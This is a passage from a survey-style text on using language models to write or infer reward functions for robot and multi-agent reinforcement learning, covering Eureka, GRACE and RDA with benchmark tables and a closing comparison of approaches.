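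Language models can write a whole reward function as code. Eureka (2023), the best-known early system, gives a language model the simulator's code and a description of the task, trains a robot on each reward the model writes, and has the model improve the code using statistics from training. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two later systems, one that revises its code without training a new policy each time and one that works without new interaction with the environment.

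Eureka isn't a form of IRL, because it starts from a description of the task and needs a measure of success. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to infer the reward from demonstrations instead:

1. The model reads some demonstrations and writes several candidate reward functions in Python.
2. A program scores each candidate by how well it separates the demonstrators' states from "negative" states, which come from random behaviour. The model sees the states that a candidate gets wrong and rewrites the code. The best versions survive to the next round.
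3. An agent trains on the best reward so far. The states that it visits join the negative examples, and the search can start again.

On 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds, eight demonstrations were enough to produce a reward that perfectly separated the two kinds of state. The next table shows how often agents then succeeded at some of the tasks. GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, was given 2,000 demonstrations per task.

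| Task | Trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Pick up an object at a described location | 21% | 26% | 0% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Several tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

The matching door shows that a reward can classify states perfectly and still train an agent badly. Sapora and colleagues explain that a correct reward may give too little guidance along the way. When this happens, they have the language model rewrite the code so that the reward rises steadily over a demonstration.

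They also tested GRACE on simulated robots, where it took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. Its rewards led to higher returns than two adversarial methods with 200 demonstrations for a four-legged robot, but lower returns for a humanoid (about 5,900 compared with 6,500). Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state.

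GRACE needs no description of the task, but its designers still made choices that affect the reward. In BabyAI, they counted only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example, because they knew that an episode ends on success. In a test with phone apps, the positive examples came from people using a clock app and the negative ones from other apps, so a reward that only recognised the clock app would separate most of them.

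The choice of negative examples would matter even more for driving. Random driving ends in crashes, so a program could separate it from considerate driving by checking for collisions. To learn what makes driving considerate, the algorithm would need negative examples from drivers who are skilled but selfish, and someone would have to label them. The third step may help, since the agent becomes more skilled during training, but it treats everything the agent does as a negative example, including any considerate driving.

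In *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a language model finds the structure of the reward program, and a numerical search sets its parameters using a few demonstrations. The program measures progress as a potential, so the added reward doesn't change the best behaviour. In another system, ELEMENTAL, a model writes the features and IRL learns the weights. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey that covers ELEMENTAL, warns that reward programs shift much of the difficulty to dividing up the task, designing features and measuring the state reliably.

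### Does the work move to prompts and checks?

A reward can produce success in a way nobody wanted. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot was supposed to push a package gently to a target, but with Eureka's reward it threw the package. Eureka's only feedback is numbers from training, and a throw and a push can produce similar numbers.

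In Lee and colleagues' system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), a vision-capable model reviews videos of the trained robot. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, scores each one, describes what went wrong and revises the reward code. In one round, the robot leaned on the package with its torso. RDA then changed the code so that the robot was rewarded for moving the package only when both hands touched it.

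| Reward | Alignment, 12 table-top tasks | Success, 12 table-top tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Alignment means how well the behaviour follows the instruction. The language model GPT-4.1 scored it by rating videos on a five-point scale. RDA uses GPT-5, a later model from the same company, to design rewards, so GPT-4.1 may miss some of the same faults as GPT-5. The comparison with people is also unfair for the humanoid tasks. The benchmark came without written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, which the people who designed the benchmark's rewards could not have followed. The success rates don't have this problem, and the human rewards did far worse on them.

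RDA reduces the work of writing and tuning code but moves part of that work to writing the instruction. "Push the package to the target" would allow the robot to lean on the package, so somebody has to think to ask for more. An instruction to drive considerately is vaguer still, and the model, instead of a person, would have to choose numbers like Koev's seventeen, including the yielding bonus, speed thresholds and distances. Since the reward is readable code, the designer could at least check these numbers as Knox and colleagues recommend, which should take less time than choosing them.

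Another part of the work moves to computers. RDA runs for five rounds with four or eight candidate rewards in each, and trains a policy for every candidate, for a total of 20 or 40 training runs. On two of the tasks, reducing the candidates from eight to one per round lowered the average success rate from 100 to 20 per cent.

RDA also has trouble when the reward for one subtask conflicts with a later subtask. In a basketball task, the robot earned so much for catching the ball that it hardly tried to throw it. Koev's reward has a similar conflict, since a car can keep earning the yielding bonus by never crossing. Better models would probably detect more of these problems in the videos, but a person would still have to specify how long a considerate car should wait.

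### What each approach still asks of the designer

| Approach | What it learns | What the designer still chooses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | Which rewards agents share | Network sizes, loss weights and the range of the shared reward | Every agent's reward at each step |
| Altruism inference (PORP) | What each agent wants and how much it cares about others | Welfare as the social signal, priors and how rational agents are | Known transitions and the same agents with different partners |
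| MA-UITD | Each agent's reward | The quantities that the reward may depend on | Joint recordings of all the agents |
| Calibrated features | How context changes a feature's importance | The base features and whom to ask | About 50 to 100 answers per feature, plus overall comparisons |
| GRACE | The reward as code | Which states count as good and bad examples | A few demonstrations and many calls to a language model |
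| RDA | The reward as code | The instruction and how to judge the result | A simulator and 20 to 40 training runs |

The approach that saves the most work depends on what the designer already has. GRID offers little to a designer who doesn't already have a reward. One with a good simulator but no recordings could use RDA and spend the time on the instruction and the videos instead. For a designer who has only recordings, MA-UITD is the easiest to apply, but it doesn't separate a driver's self-interest from concern for others. Altruism inference makes that separation, and the designer wouldn't need Koev's formulas for progress, yielding and disruption. To use it on real traffic, the designer would need recordings that follow the same drivers across encounters and a version of the method that handles far more than a few thousand states.
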